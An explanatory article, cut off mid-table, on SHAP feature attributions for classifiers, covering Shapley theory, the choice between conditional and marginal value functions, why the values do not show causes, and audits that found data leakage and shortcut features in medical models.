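# SHAP values in audits of high-stakes classifiers: what they show about a model and why they do not prove causes

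## What a SHAP value is, and three claims it can be taken to support

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine learning model. It gives each input feature, such as a person's age, income or blood pressure, a number that shows how far that feature moved the prediction up or down from the model's average output. The average plus all of these numbers equals the prediction. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published the method in 2017, building on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

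Many of the models that people examine with SHAP are classifiers that output a risk score, such as the probability that a patient has heart disease or that a borrower will default. Such models are hard to interpret directly. For example, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a mortality risk model that adds up the outputs of 6,765 small decision trees, which is too many for a person to read to find out why the model rated someone as high-risk. A doctor or an auditor will still want to know which features produced the score. A feature attribution explains the score with one number per feature, and SHAP is among the most popular ways to compute one. People also routinely mistake its output for evidence about what causes illness, default or crime.

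### Dividing a prize

Adam, Ben and Carl take a quiz as a team, and the team earns a dollar for every question that its best member gets right. Adam gets five right, Ben four and Carl none, so the team earns five dollars. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) asked 52 people how to split the money in a story like this.

Under Shapley's rule, players join the team one at a time, and each player's contribution is the amount they add to the prize. These amounts depend on the order. If Adam joins before Ben, he adds $5 and Ben adds nothing. If Adam joins after Ben, he adds only $1, because Ben's four right answers were already worth $4. Shapley removed this dependence by averaging each player's contribution over every possible order.

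| Order of joining | Adam adds | Ben adds | Carl adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, Ben, Carl | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adam, Carl, Ben | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Adam, Carl | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben, Carl, Adam | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Carl, Adam, Ben | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl, Ben, Adam | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The averages are the three men's Shapley values. In general, for player i:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\bigr]$$

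Here N is the set of all d players, S runs over every group that leaves out player i, and v(S) is the payoff that group S would earn on its own. The square bracket is what player i adds by joining S. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction in front is the probability that, if the players line up in random order, the players ahead of i are exactly the members of S. For Adam and the group {Ben}, this probability is 1/6, since one of the six orders puts only Ben ahead of Adam.

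Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the payments add up to the whole payoff, interchangeable players get the same, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the payments for two games combined are the sum of the payments for each. The proof starts with a game that pays 1 if everybody in some group T turns up, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never add anything, so they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they share the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of games like this one, so the fourth condition settles the payments for all of them.

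The four conditions govern how to split the payoffs v(S), but they don't specify where those payoffs come from. For a quiz team, one can see what Ben and Carl would have earned without Adam, but finding the equivalent payoffs for a model is difficult.

### What the 2017 paper added

In SHAP the players are the model's input features and the payoff is the model's output. Sarpong and Commey trace this idea to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who split individual predictions among features in this way before Lundberg and Lee did, and who proposed sampling to keep the computation manageable.

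The contribution of Lundberg and Lee was to put a whole family of methods into one frame. They noticed that six existing techniques all produce an explanation of the same form:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, so the explanation starts from a constant and adds a fixed amount φᵢ for each feature present. The six methods include LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs around one case, and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee then asked which choice of the amounts φᵢ has three properties. Local accuracy requires the constant and the amounts to add up to the model's actual output for the case. Missingness requires a feature absent from the case to get an amount of zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution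 grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, the feature's amount does not fall.

They prove that only Shapley values have all three properties. Consistency matters because not every method has it. Lundberg and colleagues found that an older method for decision trees, which credits features along the single path a case takes through the tree, can give a feature less credit after the model is changed to make that feature plainly more important. They call missingness trivial because every earlier method satisfied it.

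The theorem is easy to oversell because it takes the payoffs as given. Sarpong and Commey state that the solution is unique only after someone has fixed the value function, which is the rule for what the model is taken to output when only some of the features are available. Changing that rule changes the solution.

The exact formula for SHAP values requires a payoff for every subset of features, and twenty features have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP, from the 2017 paper, estimates the values for any model by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of the subsets. The 2019 tree method, TreeExplainer, computes them exactly for models made of decision trees, in polynomial rather than exponential time.

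### Two ways to leave a feature out

Most models cannot run with missing inputs. To compute the payoff when only age is available, SHAP fills in the other features many times and averages the model's outputs. The value function determines which values SHAP can fill in.

The conditional version draws the unknown features from cases that match the known ones. For a patient of 43, it fills in the blood pressures of people aged 43. The marginal version draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones, so that the 43-year-old gets blood pressures from the whole reference group, including those of people of 80. Written out, with x for the case at hand and X for a random draw from the reference group:

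$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional formula. Because that formula is hard to compute, they approximate it with the marginal one by assuming that the features are independent. The two formulas agree when this assumption is true, but it is false for features such as age and blood pressure.

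An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how far apart the two can end up. The model has two features, each either 0 or 1, and simply returns the first one: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two features are always equal, and the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each turn up half the time. Take the case (1, 1), for which the model outputs 1. These are the payoffs:

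| Features available | Conditional payoff | Marginal payoff |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. In the conditional version, x₁ must be 1 when x₂ is 1, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. In the marginal version, x₁ keeps its usual mix of zeros and ones regardless of x₂, so the expected output stays at 1/2.

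Two features can join in two orders. In the conditional version, whichever feature joins first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 1/4. In the marginal version, x₁ adds 1/2 and x₂ adds 0 in both orders, so x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 0. In both versions the values add up to 1/2, the difference between the prediction and the average output.

So the conditional version gives half of the credit to a feature that the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues take this as proof that the conditional version is the wrong tool for finding out what a model uses, since a nonzero value no longer implies that the output depends on the feature. The marginal version has a problem too, because its third row comes from running the model on the pair (0, 1), which never occurs. That is harmless with such a simple model, but a complicated one may give strange outputs for people who could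 not exist. Researchers still disagree about which version to use, and the choice matters when a lender must explain a refusal.

Janzing and colleagues justify the marginal version with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's true features from the copies of those features that the algorithm receives as input. One can overwrite the copy of x₂ and leave every other copy unchanged, and the marginal formula averages over such changes. The marginal version is therefore commonly called "interventional", which is confusing because the intervention is on the inputs of a computer program, not on the person's true features. Janzing and colleagues need no knowledge of how the true features affect one another in the world, because the only causal fact they use is that a program's inputs cause its output.

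### Units, base value and charts

Every SHAP explanation starts from a base value, the model's average output over a reference group that the analyst picks, and all SHAP values are relative to it. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average value. If a model adds 0.01 to the risk score for each year of age and the average age is 50, a 60-year-old gets +0.10 for age and a 50-year-old gets zero, even though the model gives age the same weight for both. A reader therefore can't tell from a zero alone whether the person is average on that feature or the model doesn't use it.

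The choice of reference can completely change how credit is divided between the inputs. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two inputs, evaluated at (1, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), each input gets a SHAP value of 1/2, but with a reference of (1, 0), the second input gets 1 and the first gets 0, because only the second differs from the reference.

The units of a SHAP value also need checking, because a classifier's output can be a probability p or its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is zero when p is one half and negative below that. According to the *waterfall plot* page of the SHAP package's documentation, the package explains classifiers built with XGBoost, a widely used library for tree models, in log-odds by default. The contributions then add up in log-odds, not in probabilities. A SHAP value of +1 can raise a person's predicted probability from 10% to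 about 23%, or from 50% to about 73%, depending on the contributions of the other features.

That page's chart, the waterfall plot, explains a single case. It starts at the bottom with the base value. Each row above shows one feature, with the person's value for it in grey beside the name. Red bars raise the total and blue bars lower it, until the top row reaches the model's output for that person. The final total determines whether the probability is above or below one half, so a blue bar means only that the feature lowered the total. By default, the chart shows ten rows and merges the smallest contributions into one.

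The documentation's example is a model that predicts whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, using data collected in the 1990s. For one person, a capital gain of 2,174 dollars sharply lowers the prediction, although one would expect investment profits to go with high income. A chart of all the cases shows that a small capital gain lowers the model's prediction relative to no gain at all. The documentation doesn't explain the pattern, but recommends looking more closely at the data and retraining on resampled data to see how stable the pattern is. This is a sensible use of a SHAP chart because it revealed an unexpected pattern in the model that could then be investigated.

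A summary chart, or beeswarm, shows all cases at once. As SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page explains, each feature has a row, and each person is one dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows the feature's value, red for high and blue for low. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values. By default, the chart ranks features by their average absolute SHAP value, which favours features that matter a little for everybody over features that matter a lot for a few people. Users can rank by the largest single value instead.

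Lundberg and colleagues trained a mortality model on 14,407 Americans, with 79 features and about twenty years of follow-up. In their chart, many medical tests have most dots bunched near zero and a long tail to the right, which means the result barely moves the prediction for most people but raises the predicted risk a great deal for a few. A bar chart of averages would not show this pattern.

### Three things a reader might conclude

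Suppose a model estimates the risk of lung cancer from a questionnaire that includes a question about carrying a cigarette lighter but none about smoking. The model gives higher scores to people who carry lighters, and "carries a lighter" has a large positive SHAP value. A reader could draw any of three conclusions from that value.

A claim about the model is about how its output depends on its inputs. Here, it is true that the score depends on the answer to the lighter question, and that a person who changed that answer on the form from yes to no would get a lower score.

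A claim about the data describes how a feature and the real outcome are associated in the population. For example, people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't. This claim is also true, but the evidence for it is a count of cancers among people with and without lighters, not the SHAP value.

A causal claim is about what would happen to the real outcome if someone changed the feature in the world. In this example, the claim would be that confiscating lighters prevents lung cancer, which is false.

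The standard SHAP formulas use the model's output f but not the actual outcome, so scrambling every diagnosis in the file after training would not change the SHAP values. A SHAP value can therefore be only indirect evidence about the data, to the extent that the model has learned the data's patterns faithfully, and it is even less direct evidence about causes. It can also mislead about the data, because a feature with no connection to the outcome may receive credit for helping the model cancel out noise in another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

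In the example with the two equal features, the conditional version gives x₂ a value of 1/4. This is misleading as a claim about the model, which does not use x₂, but it makes sense as a description of the data, because someone who knew only x₂ could predict the output perfectly. The marginal version gives x₂ a value of 0, which is right about the model but would mislead anyone who took it to mean that x₂ carries no information. Neither value shows what would happen if someone changed x₁ or x₂ in the world.

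Claims about the model are the safest of the three, but they also need care. Lundberg and Lee asked another group, of 30 people, about a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the first symptom added raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3. The Shapley value averages these changes over both orders, so it is +1 for each symptom. Yet if the fever went away, the score would rise from 2 to 5, so a value of +1 for fever does not mean that the score would be lower without it.

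A doctor can make a similar mistake with a heart disease model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 43-year-old patient whose SHAP value for age is −0.22. On a chart of many patients, the SHAP values for age rise with age and reach zero at around 53. This doesn't establish that the patient's predicted risk would go up with ten more years. The paper shows a case in which the chart rises in the same way but the patient's prediction falls as age increases with everything else held fixed. This happens because changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features, which the age chart leaves out. For example, chest pain during exercise may raise the predicted risk only at certain ages.

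The natural reading is correct for one kind of model, the additive model, whose output is a sum of functions that each take one feature. Few models in use are additive throughout, though some are nearly additive within a small group of similar patients. Günther and colleagues therefore propose that whoever supplies the explanation also vary the feature, record how the prediction moves, and print the range of those movements on the same chart. If the range is wide, the doctor knows not to rely on the trend.

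Sarpong and Commey list three claims from published applied work: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They reject all three unless strong extra assumptions hold. The sickness score shows why the second claim fails. The third is about the world, which the formulas do not contain. But they seem too strict about the first. If a program's inputs cause its output, as Janzing and colleagues say, then a nonzero marginal SHAP value does establish that the feature has some influence on the program's output.

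### Seeing a value and setting it

The lighter example went wrong because smoking leads people to carry lighters and also gives them cancer. A variable that affects both a feature and the outcome is a confounder, and it makes the two go together without either causing the other. The usual way to keep track of such relationships is a causal diagram, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, give the arrows a precise meaning: each variable is a function of all the variables with an arrow pointing to it, plus some random variation. The diagram for the lighter example has arrows from smoking to lighter and from smoking to cancer, but none between lighter and cancer.

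Smoking causes cancer by damaging lung cells, so a fuller diagram would run from smoking to cell damage to cancer. Cell damage is then a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. Mediators cause the opposite error. If the model's inputs included both smoking and an accurate measurement of cell damage, the model might predict cancer from the damage alone and ignore smoking. The marginal SHAP value for smoking would then be zero, even though giving up smoking would still prevent cancers. *CAS* (2026), which proposes a score for causal effects, makes the general point that an intervention can have a real effect and still receive little predictive importance.

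Both errors come from confusing seeing a value with setting it. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among people observed with X = x, and E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average outcome if somebody set X to x for everyone. People seen with lighters are mostly smokers, so their cancer rate is high, but handing a lighter to every adult in the country would not change the cancer rate.

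*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) gives an example in which both of the ordinary value functions go wrong in estimating what a degree adds to someone's salary. Its causal diagram contains age, education, seniority and salary, and education affects seniority, which makes seniority a mediator. Someone who took a degree would keep their age and might well gain seniority. The conditional version instead fills in the ages and seniorities of people who have degrees, as if getting a degree could change a person's age. The marginal version fills in seniorities from everybody, as if a degree had no effect on a person's later position. A variant named do-SHAP replaces the value function with a causal effect, but to compute it an analyst has to commit to a causal diagram, which requires knowledge from outside the model.

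*CAS* sets the two targets side by side, and the contrast is easiest to see in symbols. SHAP divides up

$$f(x) - f_{\text{base}}$$

which is one person's prediction minus the base value. A question about causes asks for

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y(a_1) - Y(a_0) \mid X = x\,\bigr]$$

where Y(a₁) is the outcome that people like this one would have under some action a₁, such as quitting smoking, and Y(a₀) is the outcome they would have under the alternative. Nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person. Estimating the difference takes an experiment, or else assumptions about which variables confound the comparison and whether the data record them. A more accurate model doesn't supply those assumptions, and neither does a better approximation of the Shapley formula.

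The confusion between explaining a model and explaining the process it models predates careless applications of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee open their 2017 paper by listing three benefits of being able to interpret a model's output, which are appropriate trust among users, insight into how to improve the model, and an understanding of "the process being modeled". For a model of heart disease, that process is heart disease. Their theorem concerns the function f, and they give no argument for extending it to the disease. In the introduction to the tree paper two years later, Lundberg and colleagues write that in medicine the patterns a model uncovers are often more important than how well it predicts. From the long right tails of the mortality chart, they conclude that there are many ways to die abnormally early and few ways to live abnormally long. They may well be right, but the chart shows what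 one model learned from one survey of Americans in the early 1970s. Lundberg later helped Dillon and colleagues write the warning now in the SHAP package's documentation that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal".

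## Finding data errors in a disease prediction model

Developers can use SHAP to find errors in a model's training data. If SHAP values show that the model relies heavily on a feature it shouldn't need, something may be wrong with the records, and developers can check them. They don't need to know what causes the disease to do this, only which features the model relies on.

For *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* (2024), Grout, Gupta and colleagues drew on the medical records of about 50 million American patients. They trained neural networks to predict who would, within three years, have a heart attack or develop type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease). A health service could use the predictions to offer preventive care to the patients at highest risk.

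The network took each patient's history as input in the form of a list of codes in date order. The codes covered diagnoses, drugs, procedures, admissions, test results, age, race, smoking and type of insurance. Each code got its own SHAP value.

The team excluded patients diagnosed with hypertension before 2018, when the prediction period began, because those patients could not newly develop it. They also meant to exclude anyone who had a prescription for blood pressure drugs but no diagnosis, since such a person may well have unrecorded hypertension.

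To check the models, the team computed SHAP values for 5,000 patients per disease, added up each feature's values over those patients, and showed the features with the highest totals to a clinician. Some blood pressure drugs ranked high in the hypertension model. This was suspicious because the exclusion rule should have removed patients taking those drugs. Someone who didn't know about the rule could easily have overlooked the problem, since people with high blood pressure do take blood pressure drugs. The rule had missed some of these patients because of alternative spellings, coding errors and missing links between drugs and their categories.

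After consulting clinicians, the team removed these patients and retrained the model. Its ROC AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, fell from 0.924 to 0.922.

### Why the lower score was the better one

ROC AUC (often just AUC) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who develops the disease than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random scoring gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

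Suppose a patient was taking blood pressure drugs in 2017 but first got the diagnosis code in 2019. The patient is labeled as a new case, and the model is scored as correct for predicting the diagnosis from the drugs. But the patient's doctor already knew about the condition in 2017, so the prediction is useless for prevention. Grout and colleagues note that the patients they removed had evidently been easier to classify than the rest.

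A few such patients are enough to move the score, because an AUC is an average over the people who develop the disease. If 3% of them were really old cases, which the model ranked at 0.99, and it ranked the new cases at 0.922, the overall AUC would be 0.03 × 0.99 + 0.97 × 0.922, or 0.924. These proportions are invented, but the higher score could in this way overstate the model's performance on the people it was meant for.

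Retraining alone might also have produced a change as small as 0.002, and the team report no repeat runs for this comparison. The second model is therefore preferable because of what they found in the records, regardless of the score.

The fall has been much larger in other studies. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), ten models all reached an AUC of about 0.89. Removing two features that record what happens after a diagnosis lowered each model's AUC by about 0.05. In *OncoTraj* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when lung cancer becomes resistant to a drug, early versions scored between 0.92 and 0.94. Two features included test results from after the prediction date, close to when the cancer progressed. After the researchers fixed this leak, the score dropped to chance.

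A chart of plausible features won't necessarily reveal that future data has leaked into a model. In their methods section, Grout and colleagues describe patient histories that run to the end of 2018 and a prediction period that starts at the beginning of that year. This is probably a slip, since they also state that they pre-trained on no history after 1 January 2018. But if the overlap were real, the models' input would have included a year of data from the prediction period, and the top features might still have looked sensible to a clinician.

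### From an odd value to a repair

In the hypertension case, an odd attribution led to a hypothesis, then a check of that hypothesis, and then a repair. SHAP supplied only the attribution, which shows that the model's score depends on whether these drugs are in the record.

The team hypothesised that some patients had hypertension without the code for it. The SHAP value could not establish this, because other explanations would produce the same value. For example, doctors also prescribe beta blockers, one of the drug classes on the team's list, for irregular heartbeats and migraine. Patients who take them for those conditions see doctors and have their blood pressure measured more often, so they might be more likely to get a hypertension diagnosis later. In that case, the drugs would be a legitimate predictor and removing the patients would be a mistake. The evidence that favoured missing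 codes came from the records and the clinicians.

The same team's heart attack model also had an odd feature among its top predictors, a fall-risk assessment in which staff judge how likely a patient is to fall. In this case, Grout and colleagues suggest that the model may have used the assessment as a proxy for old age and frailty, meaning that it carried information about them. Age was already one of the model's inputs, so frailty seems more likely, although SHAP can also split credit between correlated features.

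If they are right, the data contain no error. The assessment took place before the heart attack and helps to predict one. It would be a mistake to read the chart as a list of causes and conclude that hospitals could prevent heart attacks by assessing fewer people for falls. The team cite the feature to illustrate that SHAP values cannot reveal the causes of an outcome. They don't report testing the frailty explanation, which one could do by adding a direct measure of frailty, retraining the model, and checking whether the credit moves from the assessment to that measure.

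Chest X-rays also ranked high in the COPD model, but it is harder to tell whether this is an error. The team say only that X-rays may correlate with the likelihood of a diagnosis. A doctor who suspects lung disease orders an X-ray, so the model's predictions may partly reflect that suspicion. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the health service wants to find people whom no doctor has yet suspected of having the disease.

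The review procedure could miss errors. Summing SHAP values over patients favours common features, so an error that affects a few hundred people may never reach the top of the list. People who went on to develop the disease made up 40% of the samples, but about 1.6% of the population in the case of hypertension, and the team acknowledge that the explanations need testing for stability on realistic samples. They also repeated the review and retraining until the clinician was satisfied. This removes features that look wrong to a doctor, but a faulty feature that looks right would survive, as the blood pressure drugs might have.

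### Editing the X-ray

Some audits change a model's input and observe how the output changes. The best-known example comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this type and examined what the models relied on.

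The researchers began with the training data. Like the groups whose work they were replicating, they took the positive and negative images from different places. The 408 positive X-rays, from 262 patients, came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering on the film, to separate positive from negative images without looking at the lungs.

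The models did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. The two sets of positive patients might also have been ill in different ways, so the researchers tried counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, but this did not help either.

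To find out what the models were using, they computed a credit for every pixel with a method named Expected Gradients:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here x is the X-ray to explain and x′ is a reference image drawn from a set D, which consisted of negative X-rays from the training data. The method blends x′ gradually into x, and α measures how far the blending has gone. At each stage it measures how sensitive the output f is to pixel i, multiplies this by the pixel's difference between the two images, and averages over many stages and references. As with SHAP values, the credits add up to the output for x minus the average output for the references.

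The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, the image edges and the shoulders. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to diagnose COVID-19.

The team then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, which divides them by about 280. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log-odds by more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's log-odds by more. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive ones, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

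These edits show that the model's output depends on the markers and the shoulders, and this evidence holds even if the pixel maps are unreliable, as attribution methods sometimes are. But edits test only the features someone thought to change, and these figures come from a handful of images. The team therefore also trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as a real infection would, but also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The original classifiers reliably classified the altered images as the opposite class.

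DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals, and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that also work there, such as how the patient was positioned. Their tests don't show how small the minority is. Because some shortcuts carry over, a good score at a second hospital doesn't prove that a model relies on signs of disease in the lungs.

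Fixing these models would have required different data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that new architectures had a limited effect, while better data had a sizeable one. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. Collecting both from a single region is not enough. The team's second dataset contained 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays, all from the area around Valencia, and models trained on it also performed poorly elsewhere.

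*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later searched the data directly for such problems, using networks that were each trained to look for one shortcut. An AUC clearly different from 0.5 meant that the shortcut was present. COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, contained shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, but three datasets curated by medical professionals did not. One of those three was the Spanish collection that had supplied the positive images for DeGrave's second dataset, so a set of images can pass a test for sharpness and contrast and still cause problems when combined with negatives from another source.

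### Removing the suspect words

Another possible check is to remove the suspect feature and retrain the model. Cho, Sutari and colleagues did this in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), with a language model that reads clinical notes and predicts whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery. Their data covered 1,956 operations, and the patient left the next day in 438 of them. They had already filtered the notes by date, keeping only those from the day of the operation for patients who left the next day.

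SHAP gave large values to words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". Staff write notes such as "likely home tomorrow" before the patient leaves, and the model was using their plans in its predictions. Cho and colleagues masked words that had high SHAP values and were on a list of discharge-related terms they had drawn up beforehand. They then retrained the model on the masked notes, keeping all other settings the same, and tested it on unmasked notes.

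The new model's AUC was no better overall and sometimes slightly worse, and it identified fewer of the patients who went home the next day. But its probabilities were better calibrated, meaning they more closely matched how often patients went home, and it made fewer overconfident predictions.

The evidence of an error is weaker here than in the hypertension case. The retraining confirms that the model had relied on the words, but not that this was wrong. A surgeon's note that the patient will probably leave tomorrow exists at the time of the prediction, and a hospital that only wants to forecast free beds could reasonably use it. A hospital that wants an independent opinion on whether the patient is ready would learn nothing new from a prediction based on that note. Cho and colleagues accept that some of the masked wording may be legitimate planning, and that a language model may guess masked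 words from their context. Because they worked from a prepared list, SHAP could only confirm suspicions they already had. They don't claim to have found what causes an early discharge, and their procedure doesn't depend on knowing it.

Sometimes the outside check only requires reading the labelling rule. In one version of the task in *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring water quality and detecting attacks on water systems, the columns that defined the label and altered copies of them accounted for 99.7% of total SHAP importance. The classifier was reconstructing the labelling rule, and its high accuracy had hidden this.

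### Watching a model after release

Data errors can also appear after a model is in use. Lundberg and colleagues tested whether SHAP could help find them, using a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take. This model is not a classifier, but the method works for classifiers too. They had data on about 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features each, trained the model on the first year, and treated the next three years as if the model were in use.

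Instead of the prediction, they explained the model's error. The payoff for a group of features S becomes

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,(y - f(x_S, X_{\bar S}))^2\,\bigr]$$

where y is the time the procedure actually took. The SHAP values then add up to the squared error for this procedure minus the average error the model would make if it knew nothing about it. A negative value means that the feature made the prediction more accurate, and a positive value means that it made it worse. Unlike ordinary SHAP values, these depend on the real outcome, so they carry some information about the data as well as the model.

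Partway through the three simulated years, the team deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common kind of software bug. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, which is unsurprising when one feature among thousands goes wrong. If 5% of procedures took place in the two rooms and the swap raised the error on those procedures by 2%, the overall error would rise by only 0.1%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. The change was obvious on a chart of the room 6 feature's contribution to the error over time.

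The team planted that bug, so they knew which chart to look at. The two problems they found by accident are better evidence that the charts can reveal unknown problems. The feature for general anaesthesia suddenly began to add to the model's error because of a temporary fault in the configuration of the hospital's electronic records, which nobody had noticed before. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, at first made predictions more accurate, but over the years its benefit shrank and it eventually made them worse. The records were correct, but new technology and staffing changes had altered how long the procedure for treating the disorder took, so the model needed retraining.

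With 2,185 features to watch, some charts will show a trend by luck. The atrial fibrillation trend is too strong for this to be a concern. Its p-value, the probability of a trend at least that strong arising by chance, was 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, and is still only about 10⁻¹⁵ when multiplied by the number of features. A hospital with weaker signals would have to decide how many false alarms it is willing to investigate.

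This kind of monitoring needs the true outcome. A hospital knows how long an operation took as soon as it ends, but a model that predicts hypertension within three years can't be fully scored for three years. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes a method for that situation. A second classifier is trained to distinguish ordinary SHAP values from the training data and those from the new data. If its AUC stays near 0.5, it can't distinguish them, and the model is using its inputs much as it did before. If the AUC rises, there has been what Mougan Navarro calls an explanation shift.

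Comparing the inputs themselves raises alarms about changes that don't affect the model. In a linear model with independent features, a feature with a weight of zero always has a SHAP value of zero, however much its distribution shifts. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Mougan Navarro found that monitoring explanations was a more sensitive way to detect changes in the model's behaviour than methods based on shifts in the data.

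Monitoring SHAP values without outcomes misses some changes. Suppose that the same kinds of patients keep arriving for the heart procedure, but new equipment changes how long it takes. The predictions get steadily worse, but their SHAP values stay the same because neither the inputs nor the model has changed. The hospital would discover the problem only by comparing the predictions with the actual durations.

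## How well SHAP describes the model itself: test classifiers, a theorem and user studies

Grout and colleagues could check a suspicious SHAP value against their patients' records, and DeGrave and colleagues could edit an X-ray and run the model again. Many readers of a SHAP chart do neither and take the chart as a description of how the model reached its output. Critics have shown that this description can be wrong, though some of their examples prove less than the critics claim.

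### An alarm with a mute switch

SHAP's description of a model is easiest to check when the model is small enough to write out in full. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a classifier with four features, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 only when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other features is 1, which is the case for three of the sixteen possible inputs.

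The classifier can be pictured as an alarm in which feature 1 is a mute switch and features 2, 3 and 4 are sensors. The alarm rings if it is not muted and exactly one sensor has tripped. In the case to explain, (0, 0, 0, 0), the alarm is not muted and no sensor has tripped, so it is silent and the output is 0.

Asked why it is silent, most people would answer that no sensor has tripped, and wouldn't mention the mute switch. Marques-Silva and Huang take a definition of relevance from formal logic that gives the same answer. Write κ for the classifier and v for the case. A set of features X is sufficient for the output if

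$$\text{for every input } x:\quad x_i = v_i \ \text{ for all } i \in X \ \Longrightarrow\ \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

A set of features X is sufficient if holding them at their present values guarantees the present output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set counts as an explanation if removing any one feature from it would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

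With all three sensors at 0, the alarm stays silent whether or not it is muted, so the three sensors are sufficient. If any one sensor were left free, it could trip and ring the alarm, so every sufficient set has to include all three. The mute switch therefore belongs to no explanation and is irrelevant.

To compute the SHAP values, Marques-Silva and Huang treat all sixteen inputs as equally likely. This makes the features independent, so the marginal and conditional versions agree. The payoff for a group of known features is the share of the remaining inputs for which the alarm rings. With nothing known, that share is 3/16. If the mute switch joins first, only the eight unmuted inputs remain, and three of them ring, so the payoff rises to 3/8 and the switch adds 3/16. If the switch joins last, the sensors have already settled the output and it adds nothing. Each place in the order is equally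 likely, so a feature's SHAP value is the average of its column:

| Place in the order | Mute switch adds | Each sensor adds (average) |
|---|---|---|
| First | +3/16 | +1/16 |
| Second | +1/4 | +1/24 |
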